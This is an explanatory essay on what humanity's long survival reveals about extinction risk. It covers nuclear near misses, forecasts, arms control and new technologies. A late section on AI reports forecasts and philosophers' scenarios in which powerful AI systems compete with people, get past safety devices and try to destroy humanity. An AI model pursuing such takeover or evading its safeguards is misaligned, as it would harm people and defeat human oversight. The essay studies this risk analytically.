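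Mills and colleagues' proposed model therefore removes one comforting explanation of the silence. But they note that most researchers who look for signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. Civilisations could also last a long time without spreading.

Humanity looks early, however, compared with the lifetimes of small red stars, which can burn for a trillion years or more. If planets around these stars were as suitable as Earth, the hard steps would be far more likely to be completed there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make those planets much less suitable for complex life. Brewer and colleagues are more cautious about what the dates show. Finding ourselves beside a Sun-like star 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is modest evidence about when observers appear around such stars. Unless life develops in similar ways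 around both kinds of star, it is only weak evidence about red stars, whose observers could mostly lie in the future.

In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors offered a different explanation for why we are so early. They calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent new ones from evolving in the space they occupy. Civilisations like ours can then appear only before the expanding ones fill the available space. If the expansion is fast enough, we would see few signs of it before it arrived, much as with vacuum decay. The argument assumes that we are typical of all civilisations that will ever exist, and it is much weaker if red stars are poor places for life. Vacuum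 decay could also create such a deadline, so someone who accepts this reasoning should treat our early date as slight evidence for a future limit of some kind. Earth's formation date still makes it very unlikely that decay comes as often as once in a billion years.

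## What eight decades with nuclear weapons show

Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 of humanity's 200,000 years, so the limits on natural extinction risk don't cover them. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but this is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

### Counting the years

If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, the constant-rate model would give these chances of avoiding one for 81 years:

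| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2.8% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The record is only about twice as probable at a 0.1% annual risk of nuclear war as at a 1% risk. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about a third. Yet the chance of nuclear war in the next century is 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. The rate would have to reach about 2.8% a year for the relative likelihood to fall to 0.1, the level at which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expressed "modest confidence" about natural extinction.

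With so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives an expected rate of about 1.2% a year and a 55% chance of nuclear war in the next century. A log-uniform prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 a year gives about 0.3% a year and a 19% chance.

The starting date matters less. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, so a war between two nuclear-armed states has been possible for only 77 years, which raises the 2.8% to about 3%. The danger has also changed over time, which is a bigger problem. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine, and the record limits only how high the average risk could plausibly have been. One year with a one-in-three chance of war lowers the chance of avoiding war throughout the period about as much as 40 years with a 1% chance each.

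Counting years without nuclear war also leaves out the times when nuclear-armed states have fought each other with conventional weapons. China and the Soviet Union clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. None of these conflicts led to the use of nuclear weapons. That may mean leaders are careful once fighting starts, but a few cases can't show how reliable that care is.

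### Near misses

Another way to estimate the danger is to look at the occasions when a nuclear war might have started.

The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, recalls in the Harvard Gazette (2007) that most of Kennedy's advisers urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and negotiations instead. At reunions after the Cold War, American veterans of the crisis learned that the Soviet force had also had nine short-range nuclear missiles to use against an invasion. Its commanders reportedly had authority to fire them without asking Moscow, though Soviet orders published later suggest that Moscow had forbidden this by the height of the crisis.

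On 27 October, American ships dropped small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The American crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was dangerously hot and full of carbon dioxide, and some of the men on board thought war might already have begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have questioned Orlov's account.

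On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway whose path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the news hadn't reached the radar operators. Officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a nuclear strike. Within minutes, they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

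What incidents like these imply depends on how likely each was to lead to war. Suppose there have been 20 of them, all independent and equally dangerous:

| Chance that one incident leads to war | Chance that none of the 20 does |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |

Surviving all 20 near misses is strong evidence against a 50% chance of war per incident and moderate evidence against 10%, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. The rule of succession gives an expected chance of 1/22 per incident, or about 4.5%. With 20 incidents in 81 years, that is a 1.1% chance of war per year, close to the 1.2% that a uniform prior gives from the years alone. So counting near misses adds very little, and any further evidence has to come from the details of each one.

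Those details can be read in opposite ways. In January 1961, an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. A government report found that a single switch, one of four safety devices, had kept one of the bombs from exploding. A pessimist can point to the three devices that failed to protect the bomb, and an optimist can answer that engineers fit four because some may fail. Petrov's false alarm can also be seen as a narrow escape or as a system in which a trained officer did his job.

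The optimistic reading has expert support. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked specialists and successful forecasters to explain their estimates of nuclear risk. Those who were less worried emphasised the long success of deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the assumption that most nuclear-armed states will act rationally. (Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.)

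One way to compare near misses is to ask what else would have had to go wrong. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leader would still have had to believe it, even though ground radar would have shown no missiles. If Orlov's account is accurate, fewer obstacles remained on B-59, because the officers on board could have fired the torpedo without a new order from Moscow. If three further safeguards each failed one time in ten, and did so independently, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. In a crisis their failures might not be independent, because the same fear or false information could affect everyone involved.

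### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy later put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this as the chance of nuclear war, but Sorensen, who published the remark in 1965, described it slightly differently, as the chance that the Soviets would go all the way to war. The Harvard Gazette attributes the same range to historians judging the crisis in hindsight, with an estimated 100 million deaths.

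The peaceful outcome is little evidence against Kennedy's odds of war, because they made peace at least as likely as war. But the odds were a guess, and he made it without knowing everything that later came out about the Soviet weapons.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use his odds to compare nuclear and natural extinction risk. They suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end the species through a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. With Kennedy's lower figure, the calculation runs as follows:

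1. A one-in-three chance of war and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the war ends the species give a 1-in-3,000 chance of extinction in 1962.
2. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year.
3. It is more than 250 times their strictest limit, 1 in 870,000 a year.

This compares the worst year of the nuclear age with a long-run average. Spread over all 81 years, a 1-in-3,000 risk comes to about 1 in 243,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 14,000. That is still about five times the natural rate of 1 in 1.2 million that the fossil evidence supported, even if no other year carried any nuclear risk. The comparison also depends on the assumed 0.1%. If only one nuclear war in 100,000 would end the species, the average risk from the Cuban crisis would be far below the natural rate.

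### Whether selection hides the danger

If 99.9% of nuclear wars would leave survivors, the selection objection hardly applies to them, because people would be alive to know that the war had happened. Even if a nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending the species if it did, Ćirković and colleagues' factor η would be only 1.06. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, imagines a version of the Cuban crisis that kills more than 200 million North Americans and two to four times as many people in the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China. Those deaths would have left at least 2 billion of the 3.1 billion people then alive, before counting deaths elsewhere.

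However, a war that killed most people would leave fewer observers, even if it left some. The "nuclear fine-tuning" argument relies on this. It borrows its name from the argument that the laws of physics look as though someone tuned them to allow life. A common reply to that argument is that there may be many universes, and living things can find themselves only in those that allow life. The nuclear version goes like this:

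1. Four near misses that each had a 50% chance of causing a global nuclear war would leave only a 6% chance of avoiding one.
2. If there are many worlds like ours, most of them have therefore had such a war.
3. A global nuclear war might kill 95% of people. If half of all worlds had one, about 95% of people alive today would live in the other half.
4. Most people would therefore find no nuclear war in their past even if one had been very likely, so its absence can't show that the danger was low.

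The arithmetic in the third step is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that a nuclear war happens in 95% of worlds if the danger is high and in 5% if it is low. Take 100 worlds at each level of danger, with 100 people in each world that avoided war and five in each world that didn't:

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| People in worlds without a war | 500 | 9,500 |
| People in worlds with a war | 475 | 25 |
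| Share of people with no war in their past | 51% | 99.7% |

Comparing only the shares in the last row still favours low danger by about 2 to 1. Under SIA, or with Thomas's method, the odds are 19 to 1. SSA gives almost the same odds if the group includes everyone who has lived so far, because people born since 1945 are only about a tenth of that total. The fine-tuning argument can therefore weaken but not cancel the evidence from 81 years without nuclear war.

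The record of smaller nuclear attacks provides a check that observer selection barely affects, since almost everyone would survive to remember them. Suppose countries used nuclear weapons in war once every 20 years on average, and half of those uses stayed small. The chance of seeing no small use in 81 years would be about 13%. This check fails only if nearly every use would grow into a global war.

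The argument's first step is also doubtful. It assumes 50% chances that the history of the four incidents doesn't establish. If there are many worlds, it is unsurprising that some world was very lucky, but that is no reason to think ours needed luck.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

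They also collected earlier surveys. The psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned a small group of nuclear experts in 1997, and Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security specialists in 2005. A 2022 tournament asked about nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. The table turns these forecasts into yearly rates and shows how probable each rate makes 81 years without the event:

| Forecast | Median | Yearly rate | Chance of 81 years without it |
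|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's specialists: a nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | 16% |
| Tetlock's experts: use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 58% |
| US public, 2024: 10 million deaths before 2045 | 10% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Experts, 2024: the same | 5% | 0.25% | 82% |
| Experts, 2022: a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 91% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: the same | 4% | 0.05% | 96% |
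| Superforecasters, 2024: 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% | 96% |

The forecasts cover events of very different sizes, which explains some of the spread. The record provides almost no evidence to settle the rest, since it favours the superforecasters of 2024 over the experts by only 96 to 82.

Forecasts for particular crises vary even more. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a 4-million-fold difference. One month without an attack is too little evidence to tell which estimate was closest.

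*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report from the same year, gives a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, most likely through an accident or false alarm. Its forecasters thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the end of the Soviet Union would be 14%. Kennedy's lower figure for 1962 alone is more than twice that, so his estimate and the forecasters' can't both be right.

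Bunn also reports that in 2022 American agencies thought there was a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine's advance stopped short of that point, so the outcome didn't test the estimate.

A more recent survey is less informative about probability. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 people for *Welcome to 2036* (2026). According to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, 78.5% expected that no nuclear weapons would be used in a conflict within ten years, and 84.6% expected at least one more country or territory to acquire them. These are shares of respondents, so they don't imply a 21.5% chance of nuclear use. Even if every respondent had put the chance at 10%, all of them could have said they expected no use.

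### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine then disrupted efforts to check compliance. The two countries hold about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads.

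Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on cutting their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, welcomed the statement but said it was not enough without action on disarmament.

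In the 2024 survey of experts and forecasters, the median participant said that a summit between rival powers would not change their forecast. They thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk. The median expert also expected a set of six policies, including a secure crisis communications network for leaders, to halve the risk.

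These judgements concern changes that a count of past years can't capture. The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in force, as they did continuously from 1994, so the most recent three decades of the record come from different conditions. Anyone using those decades to predict the next one has to judge separately how much the treaties reduced the danger.

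## Why the record does not settle the risk from new technologies

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, genetic engineering for only about 50, and some of the technologies that worry researchers most don't exist yet. We can project a past rate into the future only if the same process produces the danger in both periods. This condition can fail even when the record is long and accurate.

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. After 100 feedings, the rule of succession would give the chicken a chance of about 1% of going hungry the next day. This estimate would be at its lowest on the morning the chicken died. Some knowledge of why farmers feed chickens would have corrected the mistake, but more days of feeding wouldn't have. Russell used the example to ask whether people have any better reason to expect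 the sun to rise tomorrow. Physics at least explains why the sun should keep rising.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave human-made dangers out of their limit for this reason. Tegmark and Bostrom do the same in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, but they include particle accelerators because cosmic rays produce similar collisions.

The constant-rate model shows how little a long record can reveal about a new danger. Let μₙ be the natural extinction rate and μₕ the rate from a technology that people have had for s years. If the two are independent, the probability of humanity's record so far is:

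e^(−200,000μₙ) × e^(−sμₕ)

The value of s is 81 for nuclear weapons and 0 for a technology that nobody has built yet. When s is 0, the second factor is 1 for any value of μₕ, so the record is equally probable whether the technology will be harmless or will end humanity within a decade.

None of this depends on the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right that survivors needn't correct for having survived, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence about μₙ but are still no evidence about μₕ.

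### Technology as a class with a good record

The best reply is that new technologies are an old kind of danger. People and their ancestors have invented things for more than 2 million years, and no invention has ended the species. If each invention counts as one trial, the rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will end the species, where n is the number of inventions so far.

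The answer depends on what counts as one invention. The chance that at least one of the next m inventions will be fatal is m/(n + m + 1) under the same rule. The table uses rough guesses for the numbers in the coming century:

| What counts as one invention | So far | Chance that the next is fatal | Next century | Chance that at least one is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new means of mass killing, such as nuclear or biological weapons | 2 | 25% | 2 | 40% |
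| A broad technology, such as farming or electricity | 20 | 4.5% | 5 | 19% |
| An American patent | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 30 million | 71% |

Counting patents makes each invention look extremely safe, but it also puts many more inventions into the next century. None of the figures in the last column is believable. The rule starts by giving every invention, including a new corkscrew, an even chance of ending the species. People know that corkscrews are safe because they understand how corkscrews work, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to engineered viruses. Choosing a sensible class of inventions requires judging which ones are dangerous in similar ways, so the same-process condition applies here too.

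Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful technology policy.

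Bostrom's main example is based on the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed those materials from daily life, and he thinks many cities would have been destroyed.

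Nobody in 1933 could have learned from the safety of earlier inventions whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard to make. But the record also doesn't show that humanity has been lucky, as Bostrom claims. If no possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, humanity didn't need luck to avoid inventing one. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

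His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Most such disasters would leave plenty of survivors, so a selection effect could hardly have hidden them. No invention has done this much damage worldwide, and that is evidence against the hypothesis, but only to the extent that future inventions resemble past ones.

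The record also looks worse for people who didn't invent the technologies. Bostrom notes that the ships and weapons that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. *Homo sapiens*' better technology probably also helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

Draws from the urn aren't independent either. A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggests that some white balls lighten those still in the urn. A century of medical progress, for example, has reduced the danger of a human-made pandemic. Other inventions could darken the remaining balls. Cheap machines for making DNA are useful in medicine, but they would also make it easier to build a dangerous virus. Bostrom suggests restricting them to a few closely monitored suppliers. The risk therefore depends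 on the order in which people invent things, which the rule of succession ignores.

### Predictions of doom that failed

People who doubt warnings about technology often point out how many earlier warnings were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines on that scale didn't happen, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. Researchers increasingly expect the world's population to begin to fall this century, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh.

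When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, how much that counts against the forecaster depends on the probability they gave it. If 100 people had each predicted a separate catastrophe with 90% confidence and none had happened, they would have been bad forecasters. But if each had warned of a 1% chance, and every estimate was exactly right, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the catastrophes would happen. Warnings about extinction usually give low probabilities. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century, for instance, implies that humanity will probably be fine.

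Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Warnings about smaller disasters have done better. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the great influenza of 1918 and covid-19, so people who warned of another pandemic were right several times.

Experts have also underestimated new technologies. Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy only 12 years before Hiroshima. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly note that in the early twentieth century, the idea that nuclear weapons or climate change could threaten humanity might have seemed extremely implausible. Past forecasts are therefore a reason to distrust confident claims about new technologies, whether alarming or reassuring.

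### Whether humanity has become harder to kill

Another reply is that the dangers are new but people are now better at surviving them. Humans are numerous and widespread, which already lowers natural risk, and they have more wealth and scientific knowledge than any earlier generation. If these advantages protect against many kinds of danger, μₙ and μₕ aren't fully independent, and a long record of survival is at least indirect evidence about new threats.

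Knowledge clearly helps with some natural hazards. On average, an asteroid at least 1 kilometre across hits Earth in one century out of 5,000. Astronomers have now tracked about 95% of such asteroids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance of an impact in the coming century. If astronomers found one on course for Earth, people might have years to deflect it or store food.

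Global connection works against these advantages. By one estimate, diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. Humanity survived these epidemics, so they can count as evidence in the survival argument, but they happened because ships had connected populations that had been apart for thousands of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that modern travel has a similar effect, and they cite a 2018 paper in which David Manheim questioned estimates of natural pandemic risk.

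They also calculate how large this effect would have to be. For a natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have to raise the risk to at least 14 times their loosest limit on natural risk, or 870 times their strictest. In either case, modern conditions would account for most of the risk.

Increases that large seem unlikely for natural diseases. ÓhÉigeartaigh says he knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza reached most of the world and killed 1% to 5% of its people.

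Interactions between hazards could matter more. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, cautions that the limits on natural risk do not account for how old threats interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. For example, a government could mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, so an event that was once harmless to the species could now start a nuclear war.

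Size and wealth also protect less well against people who mean harm. A population spread over every continent is hard for a volcano to wipe out, but an attacker could deliberately reach more of it by releasing a virus in many cities at once. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and carried out attacks with nerve gas. As knowledge spreads, more people can help in a crisis, but small groups like this one can also do more damage.

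### Anthropic fragility

Turchin argues that humanity's long survival could itself be a warning about new human actions. He calls the problem anthropic fragility, which arises when five conditions hold:

1. Life has escaped a very probable catastrophe by chance, and the anthropic shadow hides how probable it was.
2. The danger depends on some quantity that builds up slowly, like the pressure in a balloon.
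3. The catastrophe becomes inevitable, or much more likely, once that quantity passes a threshold.
4. People are changing the quantity in a way that has never happened before.
5. Nobody knows where the threshold is.

Turchin illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear reactor in Earth's core that has a 50% chance of exploding every 100 million years and sterilising the planet. The chance of avoiding an explosion for 4.5 billion years would be 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Survivors could still expect many millions of years without an explosion. But if they sent a nuclear-powered probe to melt its way down to the core, they might set the reactor off. Turchin's real concern is global warming, which he thinks might push Earth past an unknown threshold into a state with an average temperature of 65°C.

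However, surviving by luck doesn't make a planet fragile. If the reactor explodes at random and nothing builds up inside it, a planet that has survived for 4.5 billion years is no closer to disaster than a new one. Turchin accepts this for asteroids, since a long gap between impacts doesn't make people more likely to cause an impact. The second and third conditions therefore need their own physical evidence.

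Survival is also evidence against a danger as great as the one in his example. If the reactor had a 50% chance of exploding every 200 million years instead, a planet would be about 6 million times as likely to survive for this long. (Turchin gives 500 million, but 2^22.5 is about 6 million.)

Earth has also been through natural tests of its climate. It was much warmer than today in the middle of the Cretaceous period, about 100 million years ago, and life flourished. Turchin objects that people could only find themselves on a planet that had passed such tests, and adds that carbon dioxide is now rising faster than it did naturally. His first objection depends entirely on whether the correction for survival is valid. The second is stronger and does not depend on an anthropic shadow, because a slow natural change and a fast human-made one may be different processes.

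Evidence about the climate itself is more useful than the argument from survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely warming of 2.5 to 4°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. One model found that a concentration of 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, could break up low clouds and add another 8°C, though the researchers were very unsure of this result. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, while Luke Kemp and his co-authors argue that scientists have not studied the worst cases enough.

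### Estimating a danger from its mechanism

When a danger has no useful record, researchers can estimate the chance of each step that would lead to it. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for laboratory research on viruses that could cause a pandemic:

1. An earlier report put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.
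2. The report judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, which doubles the figures.
3. If a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is another four times higher.
4. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, but the record is little evidence for one over the other. The chance of 15 years without such a pandemic is 99.8% at the lower rate and 89% at the higher rate. Some people also dispute that there has been no such pandemic, because they think that covid-19 came from a laboratory.

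A pandemic would lead to extinction only through further steps, and estimates of that risk differ even more. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. In 2020 Ord gave 0.01% and 3% for the next 100 years, a 300-fold difference, though he used a slightly wider definition that included permanent damage to humanity's potential. He put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 for the century, nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 and AI at about 1 in 10.

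Later forecasts for engineered diseases were lower. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave them a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called the chance of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low". They all knew that no engineered disease had come close to ending humanity. At Ord's rate, the chance of surviving the 53 years since the first genetic engineering experiments is about 98%, so the record is only weak evidence against even his estimate.

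There is no record at all for mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because the bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The group inferred this from the chemistry of living things, before anyone had made such an organism. If other researchers respect the warning, people will have avoided a possibly catastrophic technology through care instead of luck.

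### The argument about AI

Past survival also features in the debate over whether AI could end humanity. Humans have never gone extinct and no technology has wiped out its inventors, so the base rate for either event (how often it has happened in similar cases) is zero. A forecaster who starts from that rate needs strong evidence to reach a high estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%.

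Discussion didn't remove the disagreement. In the institute's 2024 follow-up study, sceptics and worried participants debated for weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least in mathematics. The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, which also depends on what AI systems do and how people respond.

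The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the argument that AI belongs to a class of technologies with a good record. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people. That would leave time to find and correct problems. They don't base their argument on humanity's past survival, and in an earlier essay they argued that no past events are similar enough to give a base rate for extinction by AI.

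Critics, including the *AI 2027* forecasters, reply that people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. They also expect AI systems to take over more of the work of improving AI, whereas people had to make the improvements to electrical technology themselves. If the critics are right, people will have less time to learn from mistakes. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will spread and improve as earlier technologies did, and the record of those technologies can't settle that.

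Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the danger from its mechanism. Warnings about AI often sound speculative because they describe how humanity might be destroyed. These three philosophers ask instead how it would survive, and they find four main ways, each with its own difficulty:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But companies are investing huge amounts of money and talent in it, and capabilities have kept improving.
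- Humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, and each country or company would gain by continuing.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone. But they may compete with people for resources, and people may try to control them.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safeguards have to be.

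Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on:

| Chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and his co-authors think the difficulties rule out the optimism of the first row, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They also consider someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working. By their formula, this person's estimate of the risk should range from 32% to 81%, though they give 24% for the lower end.

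These figures aren't directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. Their result also depends on how many safeguards they list, and they admit that there may be other ways to survive. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%. Deciding how many safeguards to list is a problem similar to deciding what counts as one invention.

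One route to survival they consider is luck: powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity, but each attempt happens to fail. They object that people would have to be lucky again and again over thousands of years. Past survival can't show which row of the table is right, because extremely powerful AI did not exist in the past, so every row fits the record equally well.

### Decisions when a mistake could be final

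People usually make technologies safer by learning from failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. This method can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Any lessons have to come from smaller accidents and near misses, like those of the nuclear age.

A safeguard that prevents an accident can also prevent people from learning from it. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety device that stops it. Because no disaster happens, nobody restricts further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest making more use of the accidents and near accidents that occur anyway. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may hardly change the chance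 of a ban.

Without a record, decision-makers have to weigh several possible rates at once. *Pandemic risk* does this for influenza by combining the yearly probability of pandemics with the losses they would cause. Its estimate of the loss rose several-fold when it included the value of lives as well as lost income.

The same approach can be applied to extinction with an invented example. Suppose a new medical technology saves a million lives a year and has been in use for ten years without a disaster. Experts disagree about whether it has a 1-in-100,000 or a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of ending humanity:

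| | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten safe years | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| Chance of extinction in the next 50 years | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people | 4 million | 400 million |
| Lives saved in 50 years | 50 million | 50 million |

Both rates fit the record almost equally well, but they lead to opposite decisions. At the lower rate the technology saves about 12 times as many people as it is expected to kill, and at the higher rate it is expected to kill eight times as many as it saves. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should expect about 200 million deaths and give the technology up. Expected deaths equal lives saved when the higher rate has a probability of about 12%. Waiting for more experience wouldn't help much, because it would take about 2,300 years of safe use to make the record ten times as probable at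 the lower rate as at the higher one.

The technology could also be kept and made safer. Suppose a precaution would halve the yearly risk but reduce the lives saved from 50 million to 45 million. The precaution would prevent about 197 million expected deaths at the higher rate and about 2 million at the lower rate. It would therefore be worth adopting even if the higher rate had a probability of only about 1.5%.

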